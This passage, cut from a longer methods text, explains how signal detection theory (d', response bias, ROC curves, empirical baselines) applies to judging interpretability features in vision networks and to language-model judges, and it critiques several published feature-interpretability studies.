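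The answer may also be clear from the texts alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a control condition with a blank description, which shows how much of a score depends on the description.

This approach would also work for people's descriptions of image features. One person would describe the feature after seeing the nine photographs. A second person, who had seen only the description, would then decide which new photographs activate it, including some that separate "wheels" from "vehicles", such as the rowing boat and the tyre. The network's activations would provide the correct answers, so the score wouldn't depend on CLIP. But it would depend on how well the second person understood the wording, so each description would need several readers.

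## Separating sensitivity from response bias

An experimenter can show a judge nine reference examples or a description of a feature, then ask them to answer yes or no to whether each new image activates it. This resembles real use, since someone inspecting a network usually looks at one input at a time. But people differ in how readily they say "yes". Someone who says it to almost every image will accept almost all of the activating ones, even without understanding the feature. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a judge's sensitivity, the ability to tell activating images from non-activating ones, and response bias, a tendency to favour one answer.

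### Hits and false alarms

When the judge says "yes" to an activating image, the response is a hit, and a "yes" to any other image is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of activating images that receive a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of other images that do.

Suppose two judges each see 100 images that activate the wheel feature and 100 that don't.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall | d′ | c |
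|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Judge B | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74% | 1.29 | 0 |

If the experimenter had shown only activating images, A would have scored 90% and B 74%, so A would seem to understand the feature much better. But over all 200 images, B is right slightly more often. The last two columns show that the judges are equally good at telling the images apart, but A needs less evidence before saying "yes".

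### Two overlapping bell curves

The theory assumes that a single number can represent how much evidence each image gives the judge that the feature is active. A bicycle gives a lot of evidence for wheels, a beach gives very little, and a round barn window gives something in between. The evidence from the activating images forms a bell curve, and the evidence from the other images forms a second bell curve with a lower average. The curves overlap because some wheels are hard to see and some other objects look like wheels. The judge says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

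Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. The curves move apart as a person understands the feature better. A more cautious person sets the cut-off further to the right, which lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

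Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to work out both quantities. Let Φ(x) be the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, where x counts standard deviations from the centre. The function z does the reverse and turns a proportion into a position. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre. If the midpoint between the curves is at 0, their centres are at d′/2 and −d′/2, so

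H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two equations for a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

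d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

For judge A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. For judge B, z(0.74) is 0.64 and z(0.26) is −0.64, so d′ is about 1.29 and c is 0. A judge who says "yes" to 90% of the images of each kind has a hit rate of 90% but a d′ of 0.

A positive c means that the judge is cautious, a convention that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also follows. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from a different point, the centre of the left-hand curve. In Landy's example, an observer with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60 has a d′ of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. The formula above gives the same observer a criterion of −0.20, so a reader who mixed up the two conventions would mistake a slightly lenient judge for a cautious one.

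As Landy explains, the criterion depends on how often people expect a signal and on the consequences they face for each kind of mistake. It is therefore not a property of the feature. Telling judges to say "yes" only when they are sure will lower the hit rate for every feature, so two studies with different instructions can report different hit rates for equally understandable features.

### Choosing between two or more inputs

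In a 2AFC trial, the judge sees one image of each kind and picks the one that gives more evidence. The difference between the two amounts of evidence is d′ on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because both images contribute their own variation. The judge is right whenever the difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). Judges A and B should therefore both be right about 82% of the time. Reversing the formula gives the sensitivity for a judge who has no preference for either position:

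d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

| Correct in 2AFC | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 2.33 | 2.90 |

The same gain in percentage points is a larger gain in sensitivity near 100%. Going from 80% to 83% adds 0.16 to d′, while going from 95% to 98% adds 0.58.

The two-choice task removes the bias towards "yes", but people can still favour the image in one position. Landy notes that they often do. Imagine a judge who leans towards the upper image and is right in 95% of trials when the activating image is on top, but in only 55% when it is at the bottom. The overall score is 75%, which converts to a d′ of 0.95. To correct for the preference, treat "upper" as the "yes" answer. H is then 0.95, and F is 0.45, the proportion of trials in which the judge wrongly chose the upper image. The corrected formula is

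d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

and gives 1.25. Without the preference, this judge would have been right about 81% of the time. Randomising the positions makes the correction possible but doesn't restore the six lost points. Exclusion rules may not help either. This judge picks the upper image in 70% of trials and would have passed the 2023 study's rule against choosing one position more than 90% of the time.

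With more than two options, the judge is right when the activating image gives more evidence than every one of the others. If there are m options, the probability of this is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. The first factor describes how likely the activating image is to give evidence x, and the second is the chance that all m − 1 other images give less. The equation has no simple inverse, so analysts solve it by computer or look the answer up in a table.

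*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) converts language models' scores on four-option questions to d′. A score of 80.4% gave a d′ of 1.91, which corresponds to 91% in a 2AFC task. Near the top of the scale, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in d′. For example, 94.5% gave 2.85 and 97.5% gave 3.31. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options harder to rule out so that scores fall between 70% and 85%, where the conversion is most precise.

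### Why finding the odd one out is different

The integral assumes that the judge knows what to look for. An intruder trial has no reference examples, so the judge can only compare the items with each other and pick the one that seems furthest from the rest.

This adds a new source of error. Suppose a trial has three items, and their evidence for the feature is 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two activate the feature and the third is the intruder. Someone who knows the feature picks the item at 0.1, which is correct, but someone looking for the odd one out picks the item at 2.5 because the other two are close together.

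The score drops a lot even when the judge's sensitivity stays the same. These are the expected scores of a judge with a d′ of 1.28 who, given three items, follows the common rule of finding the two most similar and picking the other.

| Task | Chance level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the activating image out of two | 50% | 82% |
| Pick the activating image out of three | 33% | 71% |
| Find the odd one out of three | 33% | 47% |

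The 65% that people averaged in Paulo and Belrose's five-item intruder task is therefore not comparable with 65% in 2AFC. In 2AFC, 65% corresponds to a d′ of 0.54, while with five options it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 for a judge who knows what to look for. Finding an odd item without knowing what to look for is harder, so the sensitivity behind the intruder score must be at least 1.5, nearly three times the 2AFC value. Subtracting the chance level from each score would raise the intruder result relative to the 2AFC result, but it wouldn't correct for the difference in the judge's decision.

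An exact d′ requires a model of how people find the odd item. Craven (1992), in *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, simulated such judgments and tabulated d′ for 3 to 32 items. However, Versfeld, Dai and Green, in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task*, showed that the commonly used rule for picking the odd item is best when the observations in a trial are highly correlated, but a different rule is best when they are independent. Observations can be highly correlated, for example, because everything in a trial shifts up or down together and only the differences are informative.

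Intruder trials with features are probably closer to the first case, because each trial may concern a new feature and the judge has no fixed standard to compare the items with. But these models assume that the items differ along one scale, and texts also differ in subject, style and length, so a d′ from the table is at best a rough guide. Experimenters who want to compare intruder and 2AFC results would do better to test some of the same features in both tasks.

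### What confidence ratings add

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether the two bell curves describe the judge well. Confidence ratings can, because they show what the rates would have been at several cut-offs. If a judge rates 100 activating images and 100 others on a four-step scale, for example, the ratings give three pairs of rates, one for each cut-off between steps.

| Answer | Activating images | Other images |
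|---|---|---|
| Sure it activates | 57 | 10 |
| Think it activates | 21 | 20 |
| Think it doesn't | 14 | 30 |
| Sure it doesn't | 8 | 40 |

The analyst first counts only the top row as "yes", then the top two rows, then the top three. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

| Rows counted as "yes" | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| Top two | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
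| Top three | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A judge who guesses produces a diagonal line, and a better judge produces a curve that bulges towards the upper left corner. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The area is also the probability that a random activating image gives the judge more evidence than a random image of the other kind. Landy shows that it therefore equals the proportion correct in 2AFC, so researchers can compare the two tasks without assuming a particular shape for the curves.

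If the two bell curves were equally wide, d′ would be the same at every cut-off. In this example it falls from 1.46 to 1.15, so two judges with identical understanding could seem to differ only because one was more cautious. The analyst can find the cause by plotting z(H) against z(F). Equally wide curves would give a straight line with a slope of 1, but the slope here is 0.80, so the curve for activating images is 1.25 times as wide as the other.

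Unequal widths seem likely in feature studies. Activating images may range from a close-up of a tyre to a street with one distant car, especially if the experimenter samples them from several levels of activation. Slopes around 0.80 are also typical of human recognition memory, according to Cacioli.

A measure called dₐ allows for the difference in width. If s is the slope,

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

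All three cut-offs in the example give a dₐ of about 1.32, and the corresponding area under the curve is 0.82. Joining the plotted points with straight lines gives only 0.80, because the lines cut off part of the bulge. (Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F), but that version gives a different value at each cut-off.)

### Perfect scores and small numbers of trials

The formula for d′ has no finite value when a judge accepts every activating image or rejects every non-activating one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in feature studies, which may collect only a few answers about each feature. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count of each of the four outcomes, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(activating trials + 1), and the false-alarm rate changes in the same way.

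A judge with 10 hits out of 10 and 1 false alarm out of 10 has corrected rates of 10.5/11 = 0.955 and 1.5/11 = 0.136, which give a d′ of 1.69 + 1.10 = 2.79. Some analysts correct only the perfect score, which would give 2.97 here. Landy cites a 1995 analysis by Hautus that found it less biased to correct every score. The correction makes little difference when there are many trials and no extreme scores. In Landy's example, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

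The corrected value depends on the number of trials as well as on the judge. With 100 hits out of 100 and 10 false alarms out of 100, the proportions are the same as before but d′ is 3.84. With ten trials of each kind, the highest possible d′ is 3.38. An experimenter who compares features should therefore use the same number of trials for each, and make the task harder if many scores reach the maximum.

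Even without perfect scores, the estimate of d′ for one feature is imprecise. Thirty 2AFC answers, 80% of them correct, give a d′ of 1.19 with a standard error of about 0.37. For an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, thirty yes/no answers, half of them about activating images, give a standard error of about 0.49. Matching the 2AFC precision would take about 52 yes/no trials, but each 2AFC trial needs two images and takes longer to view.

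### Features that are rarely active

The hit rate H is calculated only from activating images and the false-alarm rate F only from non-activating ones, so d′ doesn't depend on the proportion of each that the experimenter shows. If a sparse feature is active on 3% of photographs, a random sample of 100 will contain about three activating ones, far too few to estimate H. The experimenter can instead use activating images in half of the trials and still get a fair estimate of d′.

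A high d′ in such a test doesn't mean that the judge's answers would be reliable on ordinary photographs. Suppose H is 0.90 and F is 0.10, for a d′ of 2.56. In 1,000 ordinary photographs, the judge would accept 27 of the 30 that activate the feature, and also 97 that don't. Only 22% of the "yes" answers would be right. In general, if the feature is active on a proportion p of inputs, the share of "yes" answers that are right is

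pH/[pH + (1 − p)F]

Percent correct is no better a guide to ordinary photographs, because this judge would be right 90% of the time, while someone who always said "no" would be right 97%.

The judge would make the fewest mistakes in this case with a more cautious criterion, c = 1.36. With the same sensitivity, the judge would then accept 14 of the 30 activating photographs and make 4 false alarms, so 78% of the "yes" answers would be right. Landy reports that when one kind of trial becomes rarer, observers usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers studying how well people would spot a rare feature in practice should therefore tell participants how rare it is, and report c and the expected share of correct "yes" answers along with d′.

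### Pooling judges and features

When each person gives few answers, pooling everyone's hits and false alarms to compute a single d′ usually underestimates sensitivity. Suppose judge A (H = 0.90, F = 0.50) is pooled with a more cautious judge (H = 0.50, F = 0.10). Both judges have a d′ of 1.28, but their pooled rates of 0.70 and 0.30 give a d′ of 1.05. The pooled estimate is lower because it treats the difference between their cut-offs as noise in the evidence.

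Pooling features has a similar effect. A judge with a d′ of 3 on one feature and 0 on another would be expected to score 98% and 50% on 2AFC. The average score, 74%, converts to a d′ of 0.92, well below the average d′ of 1.5. This matters for the networks in the 2023 comparison, where people were nearly always right about some units and close to guessing on others. A network's average score of 80% converts to a d′ of 1.19, but the average of its units' d′ values would be higher.

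Pooling can also make judges appear sensitive when they are not. Suppose activating images appear in 80 of 100 trials for one feature and 20 of 100 for another, and judges notice how common they are. The judges then say "yes" 80% of the time for the first feature and 20% for the second, without looking at the images. For each feature, H equals F and d′ is 0. But when the analyst pools the trials, the hit rate is 0.68, the false-alarm rate is 0.32 and d′ is 0.94. Using the same proportion of activating images for every feature prevents this.

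Computing d′ separately for every judge and feature avoids pooling but leaves too few answers in each group. A better solution is a version of the mixed model that researchers use to separate differences between people from differences between features. It describes each answer with

z(probability of "yes") = d′x − c

where x is ½ for an activating image and −½ for any other. The model lets both d′ and c vary across judges and features, and estimates the typical values and the amount of variation from all the answers together. It also copes with perfect scores without a special correction, because it doesn't compute a separate hit rate for each judge and feature.

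### What feature studies report

Feature studies have mostly reported the proportion correct rather than d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). Klindt et al. and Zimmermann et al. report proportion correct for two-choice trials, and Paulo & Belrose and Jedryszek & Crook report it for intruder trials. Colin et al. score clicks on their own scale.

Reporting only accuracy is a small omission in a 2AFC task. If judges don't favour a position and every unit gets the same number of answers, converting the scores to d′ doesn't change the ranking of the units. The conversion matters more when researchers compare different tasks, average over units of very different difficulty, or subtract a baseline. Reporting only accuracy is a more serious problem in yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a text activates a feature, because accuracy then depends on both sensitivity and bias.

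Zimmermann and colleagues released data from their 2023 study that would support a fuller analysis. Each answer includes the choice, a three-step confidence rating and the reaction time. If the analyst also knows where each query appeared, the choice and the rating together form a six-step scale from "upper image, very confident" to "lower image, very confident". The analyst can then treat trials with the activating image on top as signal trials and use the scale's five cut-offs to plot an ROC curve for each network. The middle cut-off shows whether people favoured one position, and the others show whether the estimate of d′ stays the same when people require more or less evidence.

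These data couldn't show whether evidence from activating images varies more than evidence from the other images. Every 2AFC trial contains one image of each kind, so the difference in evidence between them varies by the same amount whichever image is on top. The slope should therefore be 1 whether or not the two kinds vary equally. Testing for unequal variability would require a yes/no experiment with confidence ratings.

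The ratings could also show how well people know when they are right. Suppose judges answer 1,000 trials for one network and get 800 right. If they give the highest rating to 480 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones, their most confident answers are 92% correct. For another network with the same overall score, the most confident answers might be no more accurate than the rest. The first network would be much more useful to researchers who inspect features without an answer key, because their confidence would help them tell which interpretations to trust.

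Colin and colleagues' five-point ratings are harder to use this way because they refer to written descriptions, which aren't simply right or wrong. An analyst would have to choose a plausibility score above which a description counts as correct, and the curve would depend on that choice.

### When the judge is a language model

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges of features. This is useful for signal detection analysis because the analyst can read a model's leaning from the probabilities it assigns to each answer, without asking for a confidence rating.

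In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured sensitivity and response bias separately in six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in its original version and after the further training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. For each text, Laubrock subtracted the log probability of "human" from that of "AI" and averaged the difference over both orders of the two options. Ranking the texts by this average gives an ROC curve, and d′ is √2 · z(area under the curve). The criterion is calculated from the answers the model would give if it always chose the more probable option.

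The final answers alone would have been almost useless. With the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. The original version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the options were in one order and for none in the other order. A human judge who answered this way would probably fail the attention checks. But a model that always says "yes" may still assign "yes" a higher probability when it is correct, and ranking the texts by that probability can reveal this.

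As the theory predicts, changing the prompt mostly moved the criterion, c, rather than sensitivity, d′. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, c changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Reversing the order of the options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. Compared with an ideal judge, the original versions of the models all adjusted too little to the stated share, while five of the six assistants adjusted too much, by up to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Researchers who tell a model judge that a feature is rare should therefore check how far its answers move.

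Some values of d′ were clearly below zero. The assistant version of Qwen3 scored −1.01 on newspaper articles, which means it would rate a random human text as more AI-like than a random AI text about 76% of the time. Bias can't cause this, because it shifts the evidence for all texts equally. A negative d′ means that the judge can partly tell the texts apart but has the labels reversed. In a feature study, a misleading description could also lead a judge to reverse the labels, and a researcher would miss this if they treated every score below chance as a failure to see any difference.

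Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, works like a human judge's criterion, or cut-off. Three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log probability of the words in each answer as the evidence and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The criterion shifted with temperature, but the area under the ROC curve also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures. The area would have stayed the same if temperature affected only the criterion.

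The models hadn't become more knowledgeable. One fell from 59% to 34% correct as its measured sensitivity rose. Raising the temperature changes the model's answers, so the comparison involves different answers at each setting, whereas a person who becomes more cautious is still looking at the same picture. Asking the models to be cautious or lenient didn't shift the criterion cleanly either. The cautious prompt moved it by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

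Cacioli's three models were also far from the simplest version of the theory. Their slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, so a d′ from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates would have depended heavily on the cut-off. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they assessed their own answers instead of images or texts given to them. Laubrock's task is closer to judging a feature, and it avoids the problem with temperature because it uses the probabilities without generating any text.

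A researcher can follow the same procedure with a model as the judge. The model sees the reference examples or the description, and the researcher records the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" for each new input, with the options in both orders. The area under the ROC curve then measures sensitivity for each feature, and c measures how far the model leans towards one answer. Asking the same model about the same text repeatedly adds little, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many different texts the model judges.

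## Measuring what people score without understanding the feature

A d′ above zero shows that a judge can tell activating images from other images, but the judge may be using either the feature or something that merely accompanies it in the images the experimenter chose. To find out how much such shortcuts contribute, an experimenter can remove the information about the feature and run the same trials again. The resulting score is the empirical baseline, and it can be well above the 50% expected from guessing.

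### Elimination and matching by subject

In one trial from the 2023 comparison of nine networks, the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the queries, which makes the trial easy to solve by elimination. Colin and colleagues use this trial as an illustration in their 2026 paper and add that it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common.

A judge can also use the strongly activating references to answer correctly without understanding the feature. If the references for the wheel feature all happen to be street scenes, someone who thinks the feature responds to streets will correctly choose a query showing a street over one showing a meadow.

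Both shortcuts work because images from opposite ends of a feature's ranking often show different subjects. In their earlier study of neurons and dictionary directions, Colin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to fish scales. Photographs of fish activate it most and photographs of other things, such as dogs, activate it least, so anyone who can tell a fish from a dog can pass the test.

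Researchers usually present these scores as evidence that people know what activates a unit. Elimination arguably shows a different kind of understanding when a unit can have negative activations. If corn pushes such a unit far below zero, a judge who notices this has learned something true about the unit. This argument doesn't apply to SAE features, because their "weakest" images are just images without the feature.

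### Replacing the references with uninformative ones

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of elimination for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from around position 25,000 out of 50,000 in the ranking. These images carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50%.

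| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

If people could rule out the wrong query with certainty in some trials and guessed in the rest, a score of 60.0% would mean they ruled it out in one trial in five, and 53.6% would mean about one in fourteen.

When Borowski and colleagues showed people two queries and no references, the scores were close to 50%. This suggests that the queries alone don't give the answer away, as they could if strongly activating images tended to be more colourful. The extra points therefore seem to come mainly from the weakly activating references, which three participants described as important to their decisions.

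The comparison isn't exact, because Borowski's team used a different network and only ten people answered the trials without references. With 45 trials each, the margin of error is nearly five points. A baseline as small as ViT-B/32's could easily go undetected in a sample this size, though one of 60% probably wouldn't. Showing people only the weakly activating references would be a more direct test.

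The control also misses some shortcuts. It removes the real strongly activating references, so nobody can use them to match the queries by subject. A judge who picks the street scene for that reason still gets full credit in the original task, and the baseline doesn't correct for it. When the references make no sense, people may also rely on elimination more than usual, or waste effort looking for a pattern in nine unrelated pictures.

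Elimination could partly explain some other results from the two-choice task. In Borowski's second experiment, accuracy rose from 73% with one strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine photographs from each end of the ranking. Some of that gain may have come from ruling out the wrong query. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply with less extreme queries. A less extreme wrong query is also less likely to resemble the weakly activating references, so it would have been harder to rule out. The fall may therefore exaggerate how quickly people's understanding declines as queries become less extreme.

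### Whether the correction reverses the ranking

In the 2023 study, people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines and concluded that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. (The rounded scores give 26.4 for ViT-B/32.)

Subtraction puts the network with the higher baseline at a disadvantage, because even perfect judges could gain only 40 points over a baseline of 60%, compared with 46.4 points over one of 53.6%. An alternative is to assume that people understand the feature in a proportion u of trials, where they are always right, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline, b. The score is then u + (1 − u)b, so

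u = (score − b)/(1 − b)

This gives 0.23/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is ahead again, but the gap is so small that it could be due to rounding in the published scores.

The analyst could also convert everything to d′ first. Subtracting the baseline's d′ from the score's d′ puts ViT-B/32 ahead, but subtraction is right only if the shortcut and the feature contribute to the same evidence without adding noise. If they are instead independent sources of evidence and the judge combines them optimally, the squares of their d′ values add. The part due to the feature is then the square root of the difference between the squares, which puts ResNet-50 ahead.

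| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Points above the baseline | 23 | 26.4 | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of the remaining range | 0.575 | 0.569 | ResNet-50, barely |
| Difference in d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 | ViT-B/32 |
| d′ with independent evidence | 1.30 | 1.18 | ResNet-50 |

The data don't show which of these corrections best describes what the judges did, so the claim of a reversal depends on an arbitrary choice. The claim is also statistically weak. If ViT-B/32's original score has the same margin of error as ResNet-50's (about two points), its 3.4-point lead after subtraction has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 7.5, which includes zero.

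The scores and the baselines also come from different experiments. When Colin and colleagues ran the standard task on a similar set of ResNet-50 neurons for their earlier study, people scored 78.8% instead of 83%. They reasonably regard this as a successful replication, but the four-point difference between two runs of nearly the same task is larger than the gap between the two networks, whether or not the baselines are subtracted.

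The difference between the baselines is 6.4 points whichever correction we use, with a confidence interval from about 3.4 to 9.4 if we treat all the answers as independent. This difference is about twice ResNet-50's original lead of three points, so the lead is poor evidence that people understand ResNet-50's units better. The corrected scores are also poor evidence that people understand ViT-B/32's units better. The same doubt applies to small gaps between the other seven networks, for which Colin and colleagues did not measure baselines.

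### Matching the references by subject

An experimenter can also try to remove a shortcut instead of measuring it, as Colin and colleagues did in their study of neurons and dictionary directions (revised March 2026). They began with the standard task on ResNet-50, where some trials were easy to solve by elimination. In one such trial, the neuron was obviously not a monkey detector.

For the next experiment, the researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same labels. Ideally, a judge who saw dogs on one side would also see dogs on the other, but without the pattern that activates the feature. When there weren't enough matches, they widened the search using WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so that a search for one breed could become a search for any dog. After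 up to four rounds, they had matched references for every unit except one, which they dropped. They used the same procedure for a third experiment, on the network VGG16.

| Network | References matched by subject? | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

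About 130 people contributed to each row, and each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. Directions did better than neurons in all three experiments, so differences in subject between the two sets of references can't fully explain the directions' advantage.

On ResNet-50, matching nearly doubled the advantage of directions over neurons, lowering the neuron score by 2.6 points and raising the direction score by 1.6. The fall is what we would expect if subject matter had been helping people with neurons they didn't understand, but removing that shortcut shouldn't raise a score. The rise could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about two points. Matched references may also make a pattern easier to learn, because it is easier to isolate by comparing dogs that have it with dogs that don't than by comparing dogs with corn.

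After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly succeeded. One likely reason is that images matched several levels up in WordNet can show very different things. Another possibility is that the wrong query still revealed the answer, since the paper describes matching the references but not the queries. If both sets of references show dogs and only one query does, a judge can pick the dog without looking for any pattern. For some features, good matches may not exist. For example, the 400 photographs that least activate a fish-scale neuron may include no fish.

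People who don't understand the feature could also score differently on neurons than on directions, which Colin and colleagues didn't measure in this study. Scores for directions rose with the depth of the layer (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant. Deeper layers tend to represent whole objects and their parts. A judge who wrongly thinks a direction responds to trams, when it responds only to their windows, can still pick the tram and get credit. Repeating the uninformative-reference control for both neurons and directions would show whether elimination raises scores more for one than the other. Testing the same for matching by subject would require references from another feature that responds to the same subject.

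The choice between neurons and directions also affected the comparison of networks. People did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 when tested with directions (85.1% against 81.5%, one-sided p = 0.016), but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues argue that ResNet-50 stores more features in superposition, so testing its neurons one at a time makes it look harder to understand than it is. They cite the fact that ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which fits their explanation, but two networks are too few to establish it.

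### Covering part of the same photograph

In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people chose between two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square 40% as wide as the image. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. An advantage of this design is that the two queries can't differ in subject, because they come from the same photograph.

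The researchers tested 18 units of GoogLeNet with 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. Four groups saw nine references, which were photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. These groups scored 66% to 68%, with no significant difference between kinds of reference. The fifth group saw no references and scored 60%, which was significantly lower but still ten points above chance.

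Zimmermann and colleagues tried several simple rules to see how someone could do this well without knowing anything about the unit. One was to choose the copy in which the main object is more visible. Three of the researchers applied it by eye and were right 63% of the time on average. Choosing the copy whose covered region had the least variation in its pixels, on the assumption that a patch of plain sky matters little, also scored 63%. Choosing the copy with the square further from the centre did less well, as did using a model of where people look to choose the copy that kept the most eye-catching region visible.

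The rule about the main object may work better than the 63% score suggests. A majority vote of the researchers' three answers scored 70%, higher than the average for any group of participants. The comparison favors the vote, because a vote among three people is more reliable than one person's answer. But 58 of the 180 trials had no clear answer under this rule, and the researchers counted those as coin flips. On the other 122, the vote must have been right about 80% of the time.

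Networks trained to classify objects tend to respond to objects, so keeping the main object visible is a sensible guess about almost any unit. Because the same guess works for so many units, making it doesn't count as understanding a particular one. The scores also don't prove that participants were following such rules, since a person and a rule can both be right 63% of the time on different trials. Of the rules compared trial by trial, the one based on where people look agreed most with participants' answers, even though it wasn't the most accurate.

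Using the empirical baseline instead of chance roughly halves the estimate of understanding in this case. A score of 67% measured against the chance level of 50% gives u = 0.17/0.50 = 0.34, as if people understood the unit in a third of trials. People who had never seen a reference image scored 60%, and measured against that baseline, u is 0.07/0.40, or about 0.18.

### A control that exposed a flawed task

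Fel, Boissin and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO, a newer method for making synthetic images, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). An image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. MACO fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only how the waves line up, which keeps fine noise from filling the image.

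A pilot with 42 people placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment. Participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The units came from the output layer, where each stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". The square that reduced the activation least was often on the background, so people had to choose between a peacock and a peacock with a square over it. Without a control group, a score of 85% with MACO images would have looked like strong evidence for the method.

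For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the less harmful square onto an object of another class or onto a different part of the same object. They analysed responses from 174 people in four groups. One group saw no visualizations, one saw images made with the older method that Borowski and Zimmermann had tested, and two saw MACO images, one with a mask that hides unimportant areas and one without. Each person completed 57 trials covering 19 classes and three networks.

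Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group with the older method. Compared with the control group, MACO roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer with the mask and multiplied them by 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without help would be right about 75% of the time using MACO with the mask and about 79% without the mask.

The older method didn't differ significantly from the control, but the published differences imply that it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, which would raise a score of 60% to 66%. The 2021 experiment found a similar improvement, and there it was significant. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their significance tests suggest, and the newer one doesn't show that the older method is useless.

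Fel and colleagues also concluded that the vision transformer (ViT) was harder to interpret than ResNet-50 and VGG16. But this comparison pools all four groups, including people who had seen no visualizations. The statistical model they chose assumes that the gap between networks is the same in every group. If that assumption is correct, the ViT trials were harder even for people who had no information about the units, and the gap is weak evidence of how well people understood the units. A model that let the gap vary between groups fitted almost equally well, so the data don't show whether the assumption is correct.

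The advantage of MACO is more convincing because it comes from comparing groups that answered the same kinds of trial. But no group had photographs as references, so the study can't show that MACO does better than photographs. Each unit also stands for a class, so a recognisable picture may help mainly by revealing the class name. Testing a group that saw only the name, such as "peacock", would show whether the picture adds anything.

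The researchers also excluded 17 of their 191 recruits for scoring significantly below chance. Some had probably misunderstood the question and deliberately chosen the wrong copy. But excluding low scorers raises a group's average, so the number excluded from each group matters.

### Control conditions to include

The right controls depend on the task, but most studies with reference images could use several of these.

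| Control | What changes | Explanation for a high score that it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No references | The judge sees only the queries | The queries alone give the answer away, for example because the main object is more visible in one |
| Uninformative references | Images from the middle of the ranking replace the strongly activating ones | The judge eliminates the query that resembles the weakly activating references |
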